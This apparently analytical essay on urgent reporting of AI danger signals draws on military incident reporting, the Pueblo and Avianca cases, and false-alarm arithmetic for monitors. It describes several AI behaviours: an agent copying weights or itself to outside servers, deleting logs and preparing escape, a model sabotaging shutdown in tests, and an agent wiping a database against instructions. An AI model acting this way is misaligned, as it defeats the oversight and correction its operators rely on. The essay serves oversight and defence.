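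Early reports can do harm if they contain guesses. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Change 1 to MCO 3504.2A Operations Event / Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2020) addresses this for suspected suicides. A unit must still call the operations center within 30 minutes of hearing about an incident, but it may not report a death as a suicide until a competent medical authority confirms it. Until then, the unit reports a deceased Marine and describes only the physical cause, such as a gunshot wound to the head.

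This keeps most of the speed because the unit reports what it has found and leaves the explanation for later. The drawback is that the unit doesn't have to report a suspected suicide attempt at all if the person survives without serious injury and doctors have not confirmed that it was an attempt. An urgent AI warning could likewise report that a model had copied files to an outside server, without claiming that it was trying to escape. But the warning should go out even if no one can say why the model did it.

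### The first to know must report

When several units know about an incident, each may assume that another has already called. The 2018 Air Force manual addressed this by making the first command post to learn of an event responsible for reporting it. The controller could quickly check the chat room for an existing report, but could not delay to find out whether another unit was preparing one. The 2026 instruction gives the duty to the first installation, wing or delta commander who learns of an event (a delta is the Space Force's equivalent of a wing). That commander must report even if the information is also being sent through other channels.

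If two units report the same incident, the service's watch center decides which one will send the updates. Accepting duplicates makes sense because the watch center can sort them out in a few minutes, whereas if each unit waits for the other, headquarters gets no report.

An OPREP-3 also needs a commander's approval, which a CRITIC does not. Two approvals at eight minutes each would exceed the 15-minute limit, so in 2018 the U.S. Air Force told command posts to seek only one commander's approval and barred the major commands from demanding to check a report before it went to the service's watch center. An instruction for an air mobility wing, 515 AMOW (2025), repeats the limit of one approval and tells the wing's scattered units to notify the host base's command post immediately.

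The commander can delegate approval of reports, which helps when he or she is asleep or in the air. But a technician who sees a problem still has to persuade the controller that the event fits a category, and then someone with the commander's authority has to agree. Commanders may also hesitate because the report could describe a failure by their own unit.

A unit can bypass intermediate levels of command when it reports. The older guidance in *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents* called for the lowest level of command to report directly to the National Military Command Center as well as to the headquarters above it. If the unit couldn't inform everyone at the same time, it had to start with the highest level.

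### When the incident is secret

A government AI project would probably be highly classified, so the watch officer who answers the phone might not be allowed to know it exists. The Air Force has the same problem with its special access programs, which are secret projects that only specifically approved people may know about. It uses a separate report for them, called CRESCENT EDGE.

The caller gives a name, office and telephone number, and the program manager's contact details if different. The caller must not name the program or give any detail of the incident. A flagword, PINNACLE or BEELINE, indicates the seniority of the people who need to know. The watch center then notifies the offices that oversee such programs.

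This connects the right people without requiring every watch officer to be cleared for every program. But the watch officer can't judge how urgent the matter is, and the warning goes no further until someone with the right clearance answers. A project with its own cleared watch center would avoid the extra call.

Encryption can also slow a warning down. The older guidance called for a NUCFLASH to go by "clear voice", an unencrypted call, so a unit didn't have to find a secure line before warning of a possible nuclear war. Today's Air Force reports normally go over secure systems, but commanders may change how they send classified information when speed in combat matters more than secrecy.

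### The WHITE PINNACLE exercise

The military practices PINNACLE reporting with an exercise called WHITE PINNACLE. According to the 2018 Air Force manual, a combatant command, such as the one responsible for military transport, chooses a unit and a starting time and sends the unit a message. The unit has 20 minutes from receiving the message to get a reply to the National Military Command Center.

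The manual includes a sample reply from an Air Force unit in Pittsburgh. The command issues its message at 14:45, the unit receives it at 14:48, and the unit replies at 14:58, ten minutes after receipt and well within the limit. The reply contains only the names of the unit and the command, the location, the times and a line for explaining any delay. It does not describe an imaginary accident.

A unit that takes 18 minutes passes the exercise, although a real PINNACLE report that slow would miss the 15-minute limit. Like the State Department's CRITIC drill, the exercise also leaves out the decision to report.

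Under the Marine order, the exercise succeeds if at least one of several reporting methods gets through within 20 minutes. This is a reasonable test of whether a warning would arrive, because one working method is enough in an emergency. But it can hide a broken backup. Suppose a unit tries two methods that fail independently, each 20 percent of the time. Both fail in only 4 percent of exercises (0.2 × 0.2), so the unit passes 96 percent of the time. That includes the 32 percent of exercises (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) in which one method fails. Recording the result for each method separately would reveal these failures with almost no extra work.

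WHITE PINNACLE has been in Air Force manuals since a revision added it around 2001, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN10-206 Publication Summary*. No results from these exercises appear to be public, and the manuals don't give the share of reports that arrive on time. Air Force units also assess themselves against checklists, but it is unclear whether any inspection findings on reporting times are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often units meet the five- and 15-minute limits.

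Under the 2018 manual, units could also post a practice report in a special chat room without waiting for a higher command to run an exercise. The watch center would try to reply with comments when it wasn't too busy. The report could include an invented incident, so a unit could rehearse choosing a category as well as sending the message.

### OPREP-3 beside CRITIC

The CRITIC column below draws on public documents from 1979 and 2015, and current practice may differ.

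| | CRITIC | OPREP-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may originate | Any US government official (1979), or any in the intelligence community (2015) | A military unit, with approval from its commander or a delegate |
| Medium | Written message over CRITICOMM | Phone call or secure chat, then a written report |
| Recipients | A fixed list, which NSA's equipment reaches automatically | Depend on the flagword: the National Military Command Center for PINNACLE, service headquarters for lesser events |
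| Deadline | Goal of 10 minutes, starting when someone recognizes the information as critical | Usually 5 to 30 minutes for the first report, from the incident or from awareness |

CRITIC requires less of the originator, but OPREP-3's flagwords show recipients what kind of emergency they face, and the need for the commander's approval probably prevents some false alarms.

A watch officer on the phone can immediately ask whether the drone was armed or whether the model is still running. But the call reaches only one desk, and the people there have to tell everyone else. A CRITIC reaches the others directly, though anyone with a question then has to find a way to contact the originator.

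## Which AI danger signals warrant a message within minutes

A CRITIC or PINNACLE report moves quickly only after someone decides that an event qualifies. Neither system's public list of qualifying events has a category for AI, so a government AI project would have to write its own. The CRITIC list is a good starting point because it includes a rule for doubtful cases.

### What qualifies as a CRITIC

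A February 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence covers possible threats that need the President's immediate attention. These include decisions, intentions or actions by foreign governments, organizations or individuals that could "imminently and materially jeopardize" vital American interests, including information systems and critical infrastructure.

The directive gives examples in four groups:

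- Hostile acts include an attack on US forces outside a war zone, the use of a weapon of mass destruction, and a cyberattack that affects military command or essential services.
- Terrorist acts include the assassination or kidnapping of world leaders.
- Political disruption includes upheavals in important countries and incidents that sharply raise tension along a border.
- The last group covers any event that helps cause an immediate major humanitarian, environmental or economic crisis.

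The Federation of American Scientists (2015) called this threshold fairly high. It also noted that the Pentagon's dictionary used the abbreviation CRITIC differently, for facts about American plans that an enemy would want to know.

Some AI emergencies would fit the list. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it) by foreign spies would probably count as malicious cyber activity against national interests. A government AI agent that copies itself to an outside server is harder to classify, because no foreigner has done anything and the resulting crisis may be days away. An official could argue that it belongs in the last group, which doesn't mention a foreign actor. But an official who has to work out that argument at 3 a.m. will probably call a colleague before sending the message.

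Under the directive, officials should send a message even if they aren't sure whether the event meets the threshold or whether the information is valid, or if they have no confirmation. The evidence can therefore be weak, but the event has to be very serious if it is real.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) explains why waiting for better evidence is risky. Intelligence agencies have traditionally divided warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, which gives policymakers a false sense of security. Copple uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that the search for certainty can have dire consequences. An attack came in both cases, so they can't show how many equally ambiguous warnings were not followed by an attack, or what the consequences of acting on all of them would have been.

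### Signals that matter only in combination

Under the 2015 directive, an event that would not normally qualify can still be a CRITIC if it is closely linked to another matter of considerable significance. But the person who sees the event may not know about the other matter. Tidwell considered reports of signs of hostile Soviet intent critical only in combination. Reporters abroad couldn't see the pattern, so they had to send each report as a CRITIC, even if it later turned out to mean little.

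*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a declassified Cold War article by Patton, describes how analysts prepared to recognize such patterns. They listed the major actions, called indicators, that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war. Evidence that the Soviets were taking one of these actions was called an indication. Some lists were written for particular observers, such as embassy staff in Moscow, who could watch for closed subway stations and missing fire engines. Together, these might confirm a suspicion that civil defense preparations were well advanced. A missing fire engine alone does not warrant an urgent message, but it may be very interesting to an analyst who has just heard about the subway. When analysts received evidence of one major indicator, they told field observers which others to look for.

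Suppose an engineer at one laboratory sees an agent request a password it doesn't need. At a second laboratory, the same model deletes part of a log, and at a third there is unexplained traffic to a rented server. Each event probably has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the model is preparing to escape. Only a watch center that receives all three reports can see this pattern. The watch center needs these reports, but most can arrive as routine data rather than emergency calls, since agents may request unnecessary passwords hundreds of times a day.

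Patton acknowledged that looking for patterns works less well once an attacker's forces are in place, because the attacker then only has to decide to attack. An AI agent that already has passwords, network access and plenty of computing power may likewise have no preparations left to make, so the first visible sign could be the harmful act itself.

### Sorting signals by speed

Patton's colleagues also sorted indicators by how soon an attack might follow, from long-range preparations to actions immediately before the attack. The table sorts AI signals the same way, using rough estimates of the times.

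| Signal | Serious harm could follow within | Suitable report |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is acting outside its limits now, or someone is stealing model weights | Minutes | Urgent message |
| A test reveals a dangerous capability | Hours to days | Prompt report to the leadership |
| A test reveals evidence of poor alignment | Days or longer | Ordinary safety report |

For weight theft, simple arithmetic gives a better estimate. The time needed to copy S bytes over a line that carries r bits a second is:

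t = 8 × S / r

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and two hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit a second. In the earlier invented case, the copying began at 2:00 a.m. and the response came at 6:40. If the files were this model's weights, the copying would have finished at 4:13 on the slower line. If the technician had decided to report within 15 minutes, the response would have come at 3:55, 18 minutes before the copying finished. On the faster line, the copying would have finished by 2:13, before the technician noticed anything, and only an automatic block could have stopped it.

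The right row for a dangerous capability depends on where the model is running. Suppose a test shows that a model can give real help in making a pathogen. If the model exists only on a secure computer, the leadership has to decide about security and release, but it can wait until morning. If thousands of people are already using the model, one of them could be getting that help now, so the signal belongs in the top row.

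Evidence of poor alignment usually becomes more informative with time. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers then gave clearer instructions that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged the mechanism less often but didn't stop completely. An urgent message after the first trials would have lacked this result, and receiving it that night would have made nobody safer.

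### How quickly people could lose control

The top row of the table assumes that some failures develop within minutes, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI malfunctions that could spread through connected networks in minutes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks some failures could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. For example, many interacting AI agents might start competing for electricity or money and exhaust the supply before anyone could intervene. For such accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an AI system that deliberately resists its operators, he prefers increasingly drastic measures, with people authorizing each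 one.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect a slower process, in which models gradually gain influence over social and economic decisions. But they also warn that at the most critical stage, people may have too little time between detection and disaster to contain the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) with the three authors describes this combination with Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers both AI systems that actively undermine control and a slow shift of economic and political influence toward AI.

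Others doubt that the danger is well established, whether fast or slow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and points out that regulators must divide limited resources among many risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less dismissive. It notes growing evidence of relevant capabilities but concludes that researchers still can't reliably tell whether these would lead to a loss of control.

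Part of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare two definitions. Under the one in the EU's code of practice, people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The stricter one requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. They mention an AI coding system that wiped a company's database after people had told it not to change anything. This arguably counts under the EU's definition but not under the stricter one, because people easily regained control. A policy expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum.

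There is little detailed research on which danger signals warrant a message within minutes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. The difficulty of interrupting harm is related to its speed, but it doesn't show how much warning people would get.

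A channel that depends on people can help only with dangers that take at least several minutes to develop. The project needs an automatic cutoff for failures that take seconds. If a failure develops over years, there may be no single moment when an urgent call would help. The case for a channel rests on the dangers between these extremes, some of which would exist even if no AI system ever escaped human control. For example, a foreign spy could steal a model's weights in two hours.

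### Five warning levels

To track the slower part of the process, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow the method that Patton described. Their work for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers in 2025, expert interviews and two crisis exercises. They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming: a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to share those of its operators.
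- Deception: it gives people false beliefs, by lying or by leaving out important facts.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Self-preserving behavior: it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains access, data or human help beyond what its operators allow.
- Goal misgeneralization: it competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to produce the right results in training.
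- Model and behavior drift: its alignment gradually gets worse while it is in use.

The five warning levels, plus a baseline, depend on where these indicators appear and how often.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
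| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Verma explains in the *Q&A* that moving from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The authors take no position on which level applies today.

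The levels are partly modeled on Britain's terrorism threat levels and, like them, describe general conditions rather than a particular event, so a watch officer can't use them to decide whether to wake someone. An isolated incident in real use means Level 2, "medium", even if the incident is a model copying its own weights to a foreign server.

The levels also don't fit some recent events very well. For example, Anthropic's models broke into organizations during tests. The tests were controlled evaluations, which suggests Level 1, but the organizations were real. The authors published their scale in February 2026, before Anthropic discovered most of these incidents. They also recognize that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use, so a project that saved its urgent messages for the higher levels would send them too late. The levels can still help a watch center judge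 how seriously to take a doubtful alarm.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Criteria for individual events are more useful to a watch officer. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed such criteria and tried them on real cases. They asked when an incident calls for an international response rather than when to wake a project director, but the two questions share some difficulties.

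An assessor applies eight criteria in order, reduced from an initial list of 27 considerations. The assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed harm: AI assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of model weights; and a developer's loss of control. For other events, the assessor looks for related incidents, rates the severity of the harm, and considers whether it could spread across borders or be irreversible. The last criterion covers near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

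The researchers asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation in each of ten incidents, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then changed some of the facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents would have led to escalation, two to a less urgent alert, and three to no international response.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
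| Users of an image generator made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot use was linked to psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
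| A company allegedly did not report violent chats before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. They were harder to apply to harm that accumulates. The image generator produced about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour at its peak, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale. The case qualified for escalation only because one criterion let the researchers assess the images together.

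Gomez and colleagues also fault some existing rules for waiting for confirmed harm, assessing each incident separately, using legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice, or looking for a single event when the harm is continuous. Waiting for harm is the most serious fault for a fast channel, because a company may detect the theft of its model weights but never learn what the thieves do with them. The researchers would escalate before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. They point to the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox.

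Untestable thresholds are also a problem at night. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that an assessor under time pressure can't easily decide whether an incident infringes fundamental rights under EU law. They suggest setting measurable thresholds in advance. For example, a technician can check in a minute whether an agent has sent more than ten gigabytes to an unapproved address.

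Several of the results would be wrong for a government project's own channel. The military case failed the second criterion because of its subject, so a project that copied the criteria unchanged might exclude itself. In the school shooting case, the company's internal systems had flagged the conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The case fails the criteria because AI did not cause the shooting, but a fast channel should prevent warnings from going unheard by anyone who could act.

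The researchers also decided that the speed at which an incident spreads should not determine escalation by itself. This is reasonable for diplomats, who may have days to respond, but a channel that works in minutes has to put speed of spread first. They also excluded intent, because assessors can rarely establish it early. A fast channel should exclude it too, as the Marines' rule on suspected suicides does.

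The test was small, and the same researchers wrote the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. The study had no independent list of correct answers, so it can show where the criteria are hard to apply but not the rate of missed or false alarms.

### When a doubtful warning is worth sending

A little arithmetic shows how sure an observer should be before sending a warning. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A true warning saves B compared with letting the news take the ordinary route, and a false one costs c. The average gain from sending it is:

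p × B − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero when:

p > c / (B + c)

Suppose a true warning would save $20 million, while a false call to the watch center wastes $20,000 worth of people's time. The technician should then call if the chance that the danger is real exceeds $20,000 divided by $20,020,000, or about 0.1 percent. The CRITIC rule that officials should send when in doubt makes sense for the same reason.

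B is the harm that speed prevents, which can be much less than the total harm. If a test reveals a very dangerous capability in a model on an isolated computer, the leadership may be able to do as much about it at 9 a.m. as at 3 a.m. In that case B is zero, the threshold is 100 percent, and even a certain finding doesn't justify an urgent message.

Nobody will know B or c exactly, but this makes little difference for a call to the watch center. If a true warning saves only $10 million, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The formula's bigger weakness is that it treats c as fixed. In practice, c is higher for the tenth false alarm of the week than for the first, because by then people have begun to ignore the alarms.

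### Ten false alarms a day

Even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms. In another invented case, a government project runs 10,000 AI agent tasks a day, and one in 100,000 is dangerous, or about one every ten days. The project's monitor detects 99 percent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

Real alarms per day: 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99 = 0.099

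False alarms per day: 9,999.9 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are real: 0.099 / (0.099 + 10) ≈ 1 percent

The monitor makes very few mistakes, but there are so many harmless runs that 99 percent of its alarms are false. Suppose the project adds an independent check that passes 95 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. The table also shows the effect of a second check that is just as good.

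| | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real | One dangerous run missed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 0.099 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 days |
| Monitor and one check | 0.094 | 0.5 | 16% | 168 days |
| Monitor and two checks | 0.089 | 0.025 | 78% | 94 days |

One check removes 95 percent of the false alarms, but dangerous runs are now missed about six times as often. The check also has to be independent of the monitor. If it relies on the same misleading log and lets half the false alarms through, only about 2 percent of the remaining alarms are real. Network records would be a better source for the check than the agent's own account of what it did.

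The warning levels could help here. If incidents elsewhere suggest that dangerous runs have become ten times as common, an alarm from the same monitor has a 9 percent chance of being real before anyone checks it, so the watch center should respond more readily.

### A low bar for the watch center and a higher one for leaders

The right amount of checking before a warning depends on the response it will trigger. The next table applies the formula to three responses, each of which would save $20 million if the danger is real. The costs are again invented.

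| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Threshold | Justified by the monitor alone (1%)? | Justified after one check (16%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the watch center | $20,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Wake national leaders | $1 million | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Shut down a computing center | $5 million | 20% | No | No |

A million dollars is a plausible cost for a disturbed night because tired leaders could make a bad decision on false information. The Cold War's false warnings of missile attack showed how dangerous that could be. The figure may even be too low. After one check, the project would still wake the leaders about four times a week, and five out of six of those alarms would be false. The leaders would soon tell their staff to stop waking them, so a real project with these numbers would need a further check or a better monitor.

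The early CRITIC system, as Tidwell describes it, also had a lower bar for field reports than for messages to the White House. Patton describes warnings that became firmer as evidence accumulated, from general unease to a conviction that an attack was coming. He also thought that having several agencies discuss each warning helped prevent false alarms. In a crisis, their committee sometimes got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after it was summoned, but an hour is enough to copy a terabyte of model weights several times over a ten-gigabit line.

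Checking therefore has a price. Suppose the value of a true warning falls by $100,000 for every minute of delay, so that a $20 million warning is worthless after 200 minutes, and the check takes ten minutes. For each alarm, the check avoids the cost of the false alarms it catches:

0.99 × 0.95 × c ≈ 0.94 × c

But it also loses 5 percent of the real alarms and delays the rest by ten minutes, which costs:

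0.01 × (0.05 × $20 million + 0.95 × $1 million) = $19,500

Running the check before waking national leaders saves about $940,000 per alarm and is clearly worthwhile. Running it before calling the watch center saves about $18,800, slightly less than the check costs. If the check takes 30 minutes, its cost rises to $38,500, and the technician would do much better to call the watch center immediately.

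The watch center can then make the check while the technician pauses the suspect agent. If an unnecessary pause costs $200, pausing is worthwhile even at a one in 100,000 chance that the danger is real. If the pause works, the warning stops losing $100,000 of its value every minute.

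## Why staff soften, delay or withhold warnings

A watch center can check a warning only if somebody sends it in words that show how serious it is. In December 1967 an NSA analyst thought an American spy ship was about to sail into danger, and drafted a message to say so. By the time the NSA sent the message, it was hard to recognize as a warning.

### The message before the USS *Pueblo*'s mission

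In December 1967, the USS *Pueblo*, a Navy ship, was about to collect signals intelligence off North Korea. A junior analyst's draft of an NSA message recommended canceling the patrol, according to *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015). NSA's managers added language that made the message informational, along with a line denying any criticism of the Pacific Fleet's plan, and cut the list of recipients. The version that NSA sent on December 29 went to the Joint Chiefs' reconnaissance center as background. It listed North Korean provocations against ships and aircraft but did not use the word "warning". The military kept its rating of "minimal risk". North Korea seized the ship on January 23, 1968, and held the crew until December.

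Eugene Sheck, an NSA officer who helped plan the mission, described the rewriting in Farley and Millington's interview *Eugene Sheck* (1980). The analyst brought the draft to Sheck's office, which directed the ships and aircraft that collected signals for NSA. Sheck thought the draft was very badly written and summed up its message as "You're gonna get your ass shot." The staff told the analyst that the draft would never leave the building, and Sheck's colleague Dick Harvey helped rewrite it.

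One cause was reluctance to interfere in Navy decisions. An NSA statement written after the capture says responsibility was clearly divided, with NSA giving technical guidance for such patrols and the Joint Chiefs handling the rest. Sheck said that NSA could never discuss operational matters, and NSA's own history concludes that a stronger message would have risked NSA being accused of meddling in Navy affairs.

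Yet the Joint Chiefs had asked for this kind of information. After Israeli forces attacked another American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, in June 1967, the Chiefs told NSA that it was responsible for reporting anything that affected the safety of a reconnaissance ship or aircraft. According to Sheck, that instruction prompted the analyst to write. But the security blog flyingpenguin quotes a passage from a 1969 House inquiry that says NSA had neither the responsibility nor the authority to question the mission's risk.

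Both positions make sense if NSA had a duty to report a threat but no right to decide whether the mission was worth the risk. The analyst's draft reported the danger and also recommended cancelling the mission. The reviewers could have deleted the recommendation and left the danger in plain words, but they weakened the whole message.

The layers of review made this more likely. A manager who approves a strident message shares the blame if it turns out to be wrong, while nobody is likely to notice a slightly softer sentence. Sheck's office also had an interest in the mission, which it had helped plan. In an AI project, a warning may need approval from the manager whose model it would delay.

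The reviewers also had no standard wording to preserve. A CRITIC was probably unsuitable for a danger still weeks away, so the strength of the warning depended on the analyst's choice of words, which anyone could tone down. If the form had required a rating of low, medium or high, a reviewer who disagreed would have had to change it, and the analyst could have objected to that specific change.

Secrecy may also have played a part. An NSA official wrote in 1992 that the agency should have removed the sensitive details so that more senior officials could read the message and understand the concern.

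It is doubtful that presenting the same information differently would have stopped the mission or even forced the military to reconsider the risk, though Mobley thinks it probably would have. In early 1967 NSA had warned the Joint Chiefs and many Navy commands that North Korea might act against the *Pueblo*'s sister ship, the USS *Banner*. The Navy went ahead with the *Banner*'s patrol, and North Korea did not react. The episode left NSA's analysts frustrated that nobody seemed to have read their work, and it can't have made the Navy more receptive to the next warning. A faster channel would not have helped either, because the military had 25 days to act on the message.

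### Avianca Flight 52

On January 25, 1990, bad weather around New York forced Avianca Flight 52, a Boeing 707 flying from Colombia with 158 people aboard, to circle for a total of 77 minutes. The NTSB's official accident investigation, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), includes what the crew said to each other and to air traffic control.

| Time | Event |
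|---|---|
| 8:44 p.m. | The first officer tells a controller, "I think we need priority" |
| 8:46 | He says the plane can circle for only five more minutes and no longer has the fuel to reach Boston, its alternate airport |
| 9:23 | The crew abandons its first attempt to land |
| 9:24 | The captain twice tells the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer tells the tower only that they are running out of fuel |
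| 9:26 | A controller plans to take the plane about 15 miles northeast before turning it back to land, and asks if the fuel allows this. The first officer replies, "I guess so" |
| 9:32 | The engines start to fail, and the first officer again asks for "priority" |
| 9:34 | The plane crashes on Long Island, killing 73 people |

The controllers responded to the first request by quickly clearing the plane to leave the holding pattern, and they thought this had solved the problem. One controller was on the phone arranging the approach, so he didn't hear the first officer mention Boston and didn't pass it on. The next controllers handled the plane routinely and even had it fly a full circle to keep its distance from other traffic.

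Controllers told the investigators that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" required no specific response. The first officer may have learned otherwise. Boeing's bulletins advised pilots with very little fuel to request priority handling, and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers.

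UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) uses a crash very similar to Flight 52's, without naming the flight, as a lesson for organizations that adopt AI. In its version, a junior pilot was too deferential to tell the captain clearly about the fuel shortage. If the story is about Flight 52, it is wrong. The captain knew about the shortage, told the first officer to declare an emergency and then asked whether he had. The first officer said yes, although he had not. The NTSB thinks the captain probably spoke too little English to notice the mistake.

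A more assertive first officer might still have helped, but the failure was in communication between the cockpit and the controllers. If the controllers had repeated back the level of urgency they understood, such as "no emergency declared", the crew might have noticed the misunderstanding while the plane still had fuel.

### How often people stay silent

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew about past occasions for speaking up. The respondents said they had stayed silent on half of them. According to HuffPost, they worked for a large European airline and answered an online questionnaire sent through company email. The researchers also observed more than 500 crew members in a flight simulator.

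*Silence That May Kill*, a study of airline crews, found that crew members stayed silent mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment or were under operational pressure. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (the heads of cabin crew). Both have considerable responsibility but report to a captain, whom they may have to contradict and then keep working with for the rest of the flight. Shift leaders and deputy managers in an AI project could be in a similar position.

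The survey relies on memory, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit staying silent in a questionnaire sent through their employer. Many of the unspoken concerns may also have been minor, so the results don't mean that crews conceal half of all emergencies.

Hospital staff also withhold warnings. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) describes a survey of more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators. Only 32 percent said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 percent in 2005. AACN, an association of critical-care nurses, sponsored both surveys with Crucial Learning, which sells communication training and so benefits from evidence that people communicate badly. The increase suggests that silence can be reduced, but the share of staff who don't speak up is still very high.

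### A word that requires a response

The simplest remedy is a fixed word that obliges the recipient to act. CRITIC, PINNACLE and "Mayday" already work this way. Flight 52 is a difficult case for this remedy, because a suitable word existed and the first officer didn't use it.

The NTSB majority listed a lack of standardized, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing causes. It recommended an international glossary, in which "emergency low fuel" might mean, for example, that the tanks would be empty in 20 minutes. Board member Christopher Hart dissented from this part, arguing that "Mayday" and "emergency" would have conveyed the danger perfectly well.

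Hart was right that the crew did not need a new word, but a fixed word works badly if training materials also contain a weaker one that sounds just as urgent. An AI project that uses "emergency" for its fast escalation channel should therefore remove "critical", "priority" and "urgent" from its ordinary ticketing system. Otherwise, some engineer will eventually file a "critical" ticket and wrongly expect an emergency response.

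The recipient should also have to ask about an ambiguous message. A month after the crash, the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to tell controllers to do this, and the FAA briefed them. A watch officer who hears that a model is "behaving strangely" could ask, "Are you declaring an emergency?" The question takes a few seconds and makes it easier for a hesitant caller to say yes.

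A fixed word can still disappear in review, as the *Pueblo* message shows, so only the originator should be able to remove it. The word can also deter people from using it. A pilot who declares an emergency has to write a report afterwards, and the investigators considered whether some pilots say "priority" to avoid this. FAA officials replied that they would take no unwarranted action against a pilot who declares an emergency, but even without a penalty, the paperwork is unwelcome after a long flight.

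### What a false alarm costs the sender

The earlier formula compared the cost of a false alarm with the value of a true one to the whole organization. The person deciding whether to call may face very different costs. Let b be the personal credit for a true warning, k the personal cost of a false one, and s the penalty for staying silent about a real danger. If p is the probability that the danger is real, sending a warning is better for the sender when:

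p × b − (1 − p) × k > −p × s

This simplifies to:

p > k / (b + s + k)

Suppose a false alarm hurts an engineer's reputation ten times as much as a true one helps it. The table uses this and other invented numbers to show the effect of protecting people who raise false alarms in good faith, of creating a duty to report, and of doing both.

| Policy | b | k | s | How sure the engineer must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
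| Neither | 1 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Protection for false alarms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Duty to report | 1 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

In the earlier example, a call to the watch center was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 0.1 percent. An engineer who thought only about reputation would wait until the danger was almost certain. Most engineers also care about the danger itself, so their thresholds should be lower than that, but still far enough above 0.1 percent to delay or prevent some worthwhile calls.

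Protection alone leaves the threshold for warning far too high in this example, because the engineer still faces no penalty for staying silent. The Joint Chiefs' instruction after the *Liberty* attack suggests that a duty to warn can work, since it led a junior analyst to challenge a Navy mission. But a severe penalty for silence could lead people to hide that they noticed anything. A modest penalty seems safer, combined with CRITIC's existing instruction to send when in doubt.

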